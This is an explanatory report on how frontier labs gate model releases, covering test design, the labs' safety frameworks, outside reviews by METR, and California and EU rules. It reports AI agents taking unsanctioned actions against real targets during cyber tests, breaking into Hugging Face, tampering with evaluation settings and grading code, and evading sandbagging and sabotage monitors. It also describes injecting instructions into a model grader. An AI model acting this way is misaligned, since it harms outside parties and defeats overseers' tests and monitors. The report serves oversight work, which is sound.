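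Evaluators also cannot dismiss bad behavior because the model thought the situation was fake. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge with internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

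The institute then ran GPT-6 Astra through simulated challenges of this kind. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra took malicious actions, such as trying to get harmful code into someone else's project, in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, it took such actions in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much that affected its actions.

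OpenAI got a very different result when it tested for a closely related fault. It built the test after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, to check whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra 0%. A gate that used only this test would have given Astra a perfect score, although the institute's test found similar overreach in 12% of runs.

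The lab should therefore treat good and bad results differently. A harmful answer should count against the model even if the model suspected a test, as Järviniemi and colleagues recommend. A refusal should count for less if the reasoning before it mentions a test. The gate could hold the release for human review if more than, say, 5% of refusals follow such reasoning.

More realistic tests reduce the problem. For its deployment simulations, OpenAI takes past conversations from users who allow it, removes the last answer and has the new model write another. When the company used this method on a model already in service, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behavior. If the lab's estimate were 2.4%, an error by a factor of 1.5 could put the true rate as low as 1.6% or as high as 3.6%. Ordinary conversations also contain few serious attacks. OpenAI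 expected GPT-5.6 Sol to break its harassment policy in about 8.6 of every 100,000 turns, so the lab would still need its 500 harmful requests.

### Keeping the model away from its own record

In July 2026, OpenAI agents altered evaluation settings and obtained private grading code. A release gate can't rely on a test record that the tested model could have edited, so the model must not be able to write to that record.

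If an agent can run programs, the settings, the grader and the log should be kept on machines it can't reach. A trusted execution environment (TEE) doesn't remove the need for this separation, because an agent with enough access inside it could change the settings after the chip has measured the software. The agent shouldn't be able to read the grading code either, since it could then write answers to suit the grader without altering the record.

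If the grader is a language model, an answer can also contain instructions addressed to the grader, which could manipulate its grading. The lab should include some answers like that when it measures the grader's error rates.

A gate at public release also comes too late to prevent harm during testing. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI tightened the isolation of its training and evaluation systems and encrypted saved versions of Astra. It began monitoring all of the model's tool use, with staff on call to stop it, and added an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before employees can use it.

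### Submitting models with known faults

The lab can find out what its gate stops by submitting models that it knows are faulty. It could train one copy of its model to answer requests about poisons and give another a backdoor triggered by a rare phrase. It could train a third to refuse harmful requests only when they look like a test, and a fourth to flatter users. It would mix these with sound models without telling the evaluation team which were which. It would then count how many models with each kind of fault the gate stopped, and how many sound models it blocked.

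The lab's current gate would probably stop only the first copy. The 500 requests don't contain the rare phrase, the third copy would refuse them, and nobody scores flattery. That result would show the lab which tests to add. Even a perfect result would leave some doubt, because a gate with a true miss rate of about 14% could stop all 20 faulty models in a trial by chance.

OpenAI has also tested its monitors, which look for signs of misbehavior in a model's reasoning and actions. When told to underperform in evaluations on purpose (sandbagging), GPT-6 Astra evaded monitors built specifically to detect it. Astra could also sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when asked to carry out certain sabotage tasks. A gate relying on these monitors could therefore miss a model that sandbagged without being told to. The results don't show that Astra does this, and OpenAI found it less likely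 than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

A model with a known fault can also show that a test works. OpenAI had already found that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to go beyond what users intended, so its 48% score on the new test suggests that the test can detect overreach. If no model failed the test, a score of 0% might only mean that the test is broken.

A gate's performance on planted faults only partly predicts its performance on natural ones. Planting a fault through a few hours of extra training may leave traces across many kinds of answers, making it easier to find than a fault that developed gradually. A model instructed to hide something may also behave differently from one that learned to do so in training. The lab can plant only the faults it has thought of. If the gate misses an obvious planted fault, the lab should expect it to miss similar natural faults, but stopping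 a planted fault is weaker evidence that the gate would stop a natural one.

### Secret questions and later incidents

Running faulty models through the gate tests it fairly only if the questions stay secret. Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions for their exam and published only about 20% of them. For one biology test, OpenAI had scientists write 156 questions about lab procedures the scientists had used, and required them to change several steps of any procedure adapted from a publication.

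Evaluation questions become less secret as more people and models are exposed to them, so the lab should replace some of the questions for each release. New questions may be easier or harder than the old ones. Running the previous model on both sets shows how much of a change in the score comes from the questions.

The lab should also compare each pass with what happens after release. For every incident, it can check whether any test covered the harm and how the model scored. This would have revealed the missing sycophancy test in the GPT-4o case. If a model passed a test just before causing the harm it covers, the test needs fixing. However, a period without reported incidents may only mean that nobody was looking, and a blocked model never reaches users, so later incidents can't show whether blocking it was right.

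A lab that withdraws a model should keep the model's weights so it can test revised release gates on it. The model's faults arose in ordinary training, so it is a better test than a model with deliberately planted faults. If a revised gate would still pass the withdrawn model, the gate needs more work.

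## How frontier labs decide on releases and who checks them

In the 3% example, a program compares a count with a limit and then releases or blocks the model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish procedures in which staff test the model and write a report, and senior people read it and decide whether to release the model. Software could check many steps in these procedures, but each procedure depends on someone judging whether an argument for safety is good enough.

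### Who writes the report and who decides

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the newest version on December 2. Its main document is the Risk Report, which covers the company's tests, safeguards and view of the overall risk. Anthropic's own experts draft the report, and other staff criticize it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may do next.

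Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, hear about the decision afterwards. They have to approve the report only if Anthropic's case relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway.

Risk Reports come out every three to six months and are not tied to model releases. Anthropic has to publish a separate analysis at release only if it determines that the new model is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already publicly analyzed. For a model used only inside the company, it has 30 days to publish the analysis after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. A gate that blocks a release unless a Risk Report exists would pass almost any model, because an earlier report would satisfy it.

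The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, covers three dangerous abilities: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. Each has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. Staff describe the test results in a Capabilities Report. If a model reaches High, they also describe the protections in a Safeguards Report. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and a board committee can reverse the decision.

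A model at the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical threshold needs them during development. OpenAI appears to have acted on the second rule in 2026. According to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026), the company said on August 7 that it had paused parts of Astra's development after the model crossed the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI also said in August that it was rewriting the framework.

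The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, its third, defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without further protections. Early-warning tests trigger alerts below those levels. When a model reaches a level, staff write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal governance body must find it adequate before the company releases the model publicly. The company also extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

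| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version described here | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3, September 2025 |
| Main risks tested | Chemical and biological weapons, misalignment, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, self-improvement | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated research, misalignment |
| Main document | Risk Report | Capabilities Report and Safeguards Report | Safety case |
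| Who reviews it | Other staff, sometimes outsiders | Safety Advisory Group | Internal governance body |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or delegate | Internal governance body |

At all three companies, the people who decide whether to release a model work for the business that wants to release it. Anthropic partly offsets this by giving the full report to at least 200 employees. Staff can also anonymously report a suspected breach of the policy, including to an executive who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer.

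### What a program could enforce today

The labs' requirements include all six kinds of check:

| Requirement | Kind of check | What a program could do now |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a Risk Report every three to six months (Anthropic) | Presence | Compare two dates |
| Give at least 200 employees the full report (Anthropic) | Presence | Count the people with access |
| Get the approval of the two responsible officers (Anthropic) | Authenticity | Verify two digital signatures |
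| Cover every public model as of a date within 30 days of publication (Anthropic) | Binding | Compare the dates and the list of models |
| Look more closely when an automated test reaches a preset score (OpenAI) | Content | Compare the score with the preset one |
| Keep a model's rate of lying on a benchmark below 1 in 2 (xAI, 2025) | Content | Compare the rate with the limit |
| Keep to the safeguards described in the Risk Report, or report the change (Anthropic) | Execution | Send test requests and inspect the logs |
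| Show that safeguards reduce the risk enough (OpenAI) | Validity | Confirm that the right people approved |
| Make an adequate safety case (Google DeepMind) | Validity | Confirm that the right people approved |

In a few weeks, an engineer could write a program that does most of this. The last two rows matter most for safety, but the program can only check them for a signature.

Some rules that look mechanical also depend on judgment. Anthropic's policy requires a full external review when a Risk Report covers "highly capable" models and the public version is "significantly redacted". A program could easily check that the review exists. But Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable, and its officers, board or Trust decide whether the redactions are significant. If either answer is no, the policy doesn't require the review, and the program has nothing to check.

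The Trust can request an external review in other cases. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, it had not requested one for the August 2026 report. METR, the nonprofit that compared the labs' policies, reviewed parts of that report anyway.

The execution row reflects a real failure. Anthropic uses classifiers, separate programs that monitor a model's conversations, to block help with biological weapons. In August 2026, the company disclosed that these had not covered the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and outside vendors had vetted them, often too loosely to stop even a low-skilled attacker.

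The gap came from a single setting that engineers had meant for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging, so no reviewer saw the traffic. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent during the period, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the other 440 came from deliberate attempts to test the model.

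The disclosure counts in favor of Risk Reports, since writing one gives a company a reason to look for such gaps and a place to admit them. But a small automated check could have found this one on the first day. Each morning, the lab in the 3% example could send a known harmful request through every route to its model and raise an alarm unless the filter blocked the request and logged it. It would need to test every route because the classifiers could work for the public and still be off for contractors.

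### What is public about internal gates

No leading lab appears to have published the rules of an automated gate that reads safety results before a model moves to its next stage. So outsiders can't tell whether such gates exist, what records they accept or how often they block a model. OpenAI has said that a model must pass an alignment evaluation before employees can use it. The table of contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists a review process before internal deployment. Either check could be run by a program, decided in a meeting, or a mix of both.

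More is public about ordinary software controls. Anthropic (2026) lists security plans from October 2024, which it called non-binding, on its page of policy updates. The company planned to use frameworks such as SLSA for its software, require packages to have provenance metadata, and let only approved programs run on employees' computers. It also planned to require several people to authorize access to model weights.

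These are sensible protections against theft and tampering, but none of them concerns a model's test results. Taken literally, the metadata rule requires only that metadata be present, and the TanStack malware would have met that requirement.

Labs have some reason to keep detailed release rules secret, since publishing them could help an attacker or a badly behaved model get around them. That isn't a reason to withhold how many models their gates have blocked or how many waivers they have granted.

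### A limit on lying that is easy to automate

xAI's August 2025 framework had a rule that a program could enforce without help. To limit the risk of losing control of its models, the company would deploy a system only if its dishonesty rate was below 1 in 2 on a public benchmark called MASK.

MASK compares what a model says under pressure with what it seems to believe. The evaluators first ask a question neutrally to find out what the model believes. They then ask again in a situation that rewards a false answer, for example after telling the model to act as a company's publicist. MASK counts the second answer as a lie if it contradicts the first.

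The rule has real advantages. Anyone with access to the model can run the public questions, and nobody at xAI can argue afterwards that 55% was acceptable. It would also fit on one line of the lab's gate:

`r.lies / r.questions < 0.5`

But a model can lie under pressure in 49% of cases and still pass. A result of 49% on 1,000 questions has a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 52%, so the true rate could be over the limit. The score also counts only lies, so a model can improve it by dodging questions.

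The greater dispute is over what the MASK score measures. AI Lab Watch, which also criticized the same framework's limit on answers to dangerous questions, objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of catastrophic misalignment. A model that lies when a user tells it to play a publicist may only be following instructions. A model that secretly intends to sabotage its developer could answer every MASK question honestly, particularly if it recognizes the test.

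A bad score would still be worth knowing, since a model that lies easily is harder to supervise. The limit would work better as a minimum requirement. Failing it would block the release, but the lab would still have to make the rest of the safety argument for a model that passed.

### Why Anthropic moved away from fixed thresholds

Anthropic began with rules much closer to a gate. Its first policy, from September 2023, set capability levels and listed the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without sufficient safeguards.

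In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests chosen in advance and began requiring its staff to argue that a model was far enough from a dangerous threshold. It also dropped a rule about spending 1% of computing power on drawing out a model's abilities. Its reasons were that a fixed test may miss a new risk or raise an alarm too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

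Version 3.0, in February 2026, went further and stopped listing the exact safeguards that future models will need, because Anthropic found such lists too rigid. It instead describes what a developer should be able to argue, such as that small groups of users won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

The company also separated its own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to meet alone. It argues that this is a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one loses its influence and its ability to do safety research on the newest models.

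Anthropic's policy still includes two conditional promises to delay. One applies if Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The other applies if it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models can make strong arguments for safety, and it can't yet make equally strong ones. Neither covers the situation that seems most likely, in which several companies have similarly capable models and at least one is careless. The policy allows Anthropic to pause in that case but doesn't require it to.

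The threshold for automated AI research shows why fixed rules are difficult to write. One version concerns a doubling of the rate of AI progress. Suppose models normally gain as much each year as they would from nine times more computing power, with a factor of 3 from added computing power and another 3 from better methods. Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one, so the yearly gain becomes equivalent to 9 × 9, or 81, times more computing power.

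Anthropic reworded this threshold in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July wording, the threshold is not met if AI speeds up research only enough to offset a slowdown from other causes. Suppose progress had been a factor of 9 a year and would have fallen to 3 without AI tools, but the tools bring it back to 9. Since 9 is 3 × 3, AI has doubled the rate compared with a world without it, but the overall pace is the same as before. Anthropic chose this rule because it wants to detect self-reinforcing progress, and a steady pace may simply stay steady. It admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

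A program can't check a rule like this, because nobody can directly observe how fast progress would have been without AI. People have to estimate it, and their estimates may differ a lot.

Critics mostly object to the promises that version 3 dropped. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists complaints from Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy. One is that version 3 abandons Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop if it lacked enough assurance about the risks, whatever other companies did. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

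On February 10, 2026, Anthropic said that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed an earlier version of the research threshold, and that ruling this out took more subjective judgment than it would like. Two weeks later, it replaced the policy. A suspicious reader would say that Anthropic moved the threshold as its models approached it. But it was hard to tell where the threshold lay, and Anthropic gave that difficulty as a reason for preferring arguments.

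The objection about promises is the stronger one. If a threshold is hard to measure, it makes sense to replace a test score with an argument, but the developer could still promise to stop when the argument fails. Anthropic justifies dropping that promise with a separate point about competitors, and its policy says that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". The change also makes releases harder for outsiders to check. Anyone can see that a company released a model above its own numerical limit, but it takes an expert to recognize a weak argument, and Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good one.

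### Four lapses under the first policy

When Anthropic replaced its first policy in October 2024, it listed four ways it had fallen short of the old one. Software could have found some of these lapses much more easily than others.

The first was a late evaluation. The policy called for tests at least every three months, and the company finished its most recent round three days late. A calendar reminder or the date line in the lab's 3% rule could catch that.

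The second was a change to the test. Anthropic had named placeholder tasks for measuring how well a model works by itself, then used updated tasks without changing the policy. The policy was ambiguous about whether Anthropic had to change it. A gate that compared the test set's digest with the registered one would have blocked the result until somebody approved the new tasks. It could not have checked whether the new tasks were better, though Anthropic believes they were.

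The third lapse was that some evaluations lacked basic methods for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step before answering, or generating several answers and keeping the best. Leaving these out can make a dangerous model look harmless. A program that required a ticked box for each known method would have caught these omissions. But a team can tick the box for step-by-step reasoning after one halfhearted prompt, and the list won't include methods invented after it was written.

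The fourth concerned a safety margin. The policy called for a buffer large enough to cover a sixfold increase in effective computing power, but in one area Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish that buffer. Staff relied on observation and rough predictions because no available technique could give a confident answer. If a release gate had required a number, staff would probably have made one up.

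Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. That may well be right, but the company was assessing its own lapses. It responded to three of the four partly by changing the policy, and the interval between tests went from three months to six. Anthropic says that rushed tests are worse tests, which is plausible. But if a company relaxes a release rule after each breach, the rule will eventually stop blocking releases.

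Anthropic also deserves credit for voluntarily publishing a list. Its current policy adds a roughly annual outside review focused on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a reviewer would find the late evaluation but could miss the weak technique, because a poorly done test can follow the procedure exactly.

### When outsiders read the report

METR's reviews show that a required document can pass every formal check with inadequate evidence. The first of the three, from May 2026, covered one section of Anthropic's February report, in which the company argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate.

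Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its own staff used the model. METR criticized the survey's sample size, question framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic's summary of the results also counted one missing response as a negative one. This is the same mistake as reading `null` as a low number, and a gate that required complete answers would have caught it. Catching the other problems required a reader who knew how people misjudge such questions.

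METR said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It was persuaded by information that had emerged since, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that the model had automated research in a key field.

The October review covered the risk that a misaligned model does serious damage in an important setting. Anthropic had raised its own estimate of this risk from very low to low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's best guess that "low" was right for July 2026, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

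The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The reasons matter more than the verdict here, because safety that depends on limited capability disappears as models improve, possibly within one or two releases. If METR had signed a verification summary with a single field, it would have read "low" and a gate would have passed it. The warning that the conclusion might not hold for the next model would have been lost. A better record would include what the verdict depends on and expire when a more capable model appears.

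METR based its October review solely on Anthropic's internal report, without access to the company's systems. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its own conclusions.

By November, METR had much more access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from automated research had been low in July, but thought that the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold by then.

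Greater access made the evidence harder to publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up its competitors. METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table helps readers by showing where the gaps are, but they have to take METR's word for the redacted evidence.

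### What California and the European Union require

Until recently, all of this was voluntary. GovAI says the labs' frameworks served as a foundation for laws including California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. These laws require much more publishing and reporting than independent checking.

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main requirements apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarizing their assessment of catastrophic risks and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

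The company reports some information only to the state. It regularly sends California's emergency services office a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. It also reports serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The law doesn't require an independent audit. A company that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. The law relies on penalties instead. A company may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That gives the people who sign a report a reason to be careful. But for a company with billions in revenue, the fine is small compared with the cost of delaying a major model, and it comes after the release.

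The company also writes the framework it has to follow. Anthropic's scaling policy states that the company handles requirements such as those of SB 53 in separate compliance documents. Calvin objects to this arrangement, describing Anthropic's compliance framework as a weaker alternative to the scaling policy, with no binding provisions on internal deployment. If he is right, the law may hold Anthropic to the weaker document. Amodei defends this arrangement, too, as a matter of flexibility.

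The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable general-purpose models. A company that signs this chapter writes a safety framework and sends a Model Report to the EU's AI Office before putting a model on the market. The report describes the tests, the remaining risks and why the company considers those risks acceptable.

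The Code goes further than California on checking. It calls for independent external evaluators as well as the company's own tests. Exceptions include cases where the model is about as safe as one that has already been assessed, or where the company has searched properly and can't find a qualified evaluator. The AI Office can ask for more information and evaluate models itself, and since August 2026 it has been able to impose fines. The public sees less, because companies have to publish only summaries, and only as far as these help assess or reduce the risks.

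| | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| What the public gets | The framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Summaries, where they help to assess or reduce risk |
| What the government gets | Summaries of internal risks, and incident reports | The full framework, Model Reports and incident reports |
| Independent testing | Not required, but the company discloses any | Required, with exceptions |
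| Who can punish a false report | The state's attorney general | The European Commission, through the AI Office |

A program could check whether most of these documents arrived on time. But neither set of rules specifies a score threshold that a program could check a model against, so someone in government has to read the documents and know enough to question them.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would include compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, and outside evaluators who work inside the labs. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would serve the companies it is supposed to restrain. The concern is reasonable because established labs can afford auditors more easily than new ones can, but exempting small developers would address much of it.

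### AI Assurance Levels

"Audited" can describe anything from a week of interviews to years of surveillance. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves.

Level 1 is an audit of particular systems over a limited time. The auditors see some non-public information but still depend heavily on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at about this level and recommend Level 1 as a starting point for frontier AI companies in general.

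At level 2, auditors get deeper access and examine the organization as well as its models, so they rely less on the company's own statements. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Level 3 calls for still more access and stronger evidence. Level 4 is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company actively tries to deceive the auditors, which might be good enough for a treaty between rival states. Levels 3 and 4 need methods that nobody has fully developed, and proofs from trusted hardware could become one of them.

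An audit costs more at each level because the auditors need more time, more people and more secure access. It also takes up the company's staff time, since engineers have to answer questions and lawyers have to agree on what information can be shared outside the company.

One of METR's recent arrangements with Anthropic looks like level 1. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, METR (2026) received scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, and interviewed one employee. It could also send requests to the model for ten business days. METR was not paid, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR signed off on it.

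The second arrangement is closer to level 2. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access much like an employee's. A Japanese news article, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), reports that the six-person team has company hardware, desks and nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic can't veto the publication of the team's risk analysis. However, the redactions in November show that a company can still remove most of the evidence without a veto.

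Levels like these would help the hospital in the earlier example. A gate could require "level 2 or higher, within the past six months", and a customer could compare two labs without reading hundreds of pages. But people could misread the levels, as reporters misread the build levels in the TanStack case. An audit's level describes how thoroughly the auditors checked, so a company could pass a level 1 audit, fail a level 2 audit and advertise only the first.

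### Can the auditors be independent, and are there enough of them?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no power that Anthropic can't take away.

Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Financial auditors face stricter rules. Anthropic's policy bars reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or who have relatives, partners or housemates working there, but it doesn't bar reviewers who have friends there.

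METR's record is some evidence against this objection. An organization that wanted only to please Anthropic is unlikely to have called Anthropic's report "far from adequate", and taking no payment removes one motive for leniency. Some closeness may also be unavoidable for now, because few people understand these models without having worked alongside those who build them. But METR needs Anthropic's permission to do its work, which could make a reviewer cautious even without payment. The Delve allegations also concern auditors who had reason to maintain a business relationship.

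The experiment with factory auditors in Gujarat suggests a partial remedy. Auditors told the truth more often when someone other than the factory assigned them, a common fund paid them and other people repeated some of their measurements. AI companies could pay into a similar fund, and a government body could choose who reviews each lab. Anthropic's Trust already has to approve the company's external reviewers, a small step in that direction, though Anthropic still proposes them.

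The shortage of auditors will be harder to fix. If every lab needed a team of six, the twelve companies in METR's comparison would need 72 people who could spot a flawed evaluation, had no stake in the result and were willing to turn down a job at a lab for lower pay. Anthropic has also begun working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Larger firms can supply more people, but someone trained to check whether a company followed its procedures may not notice that a model was deliberately underperforming in a test.

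A more basic problem, according to Cotra (2026) in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is that companies don't make structured, standardized claims about risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra therefore worries that talk of auditing is premature. Unlike a financial auditor, who can compare a balance with a bank statement, an AI auditor often has to judge someone else's opinion. When companies redact the evidence, other researchers can't learn from it or correct it.

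This objection applies less to narrow claims. An auditor could confirm today that a filter works on every route to the model, that the lab tested the weights it released, or that 12 of 500 answers were compliant. Starting with these claims would give new auditors useful work while researchers look for better ways to measure the others.

Gyges's point about power is the hardest to answer. METR's October review described the risk as of July 15 and appeared 97 days later, so no finding in it could have stopped anyone from using those models over the summer. Under Anthropic's policy, formal external reviewers receive a Risk Report within a week of the board receiving it and then have 30 days to comment, by which time the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have normally approved it. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board sees the report, and may later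 require this. If it did, a simple presence check could hold a decision until the review arrived.
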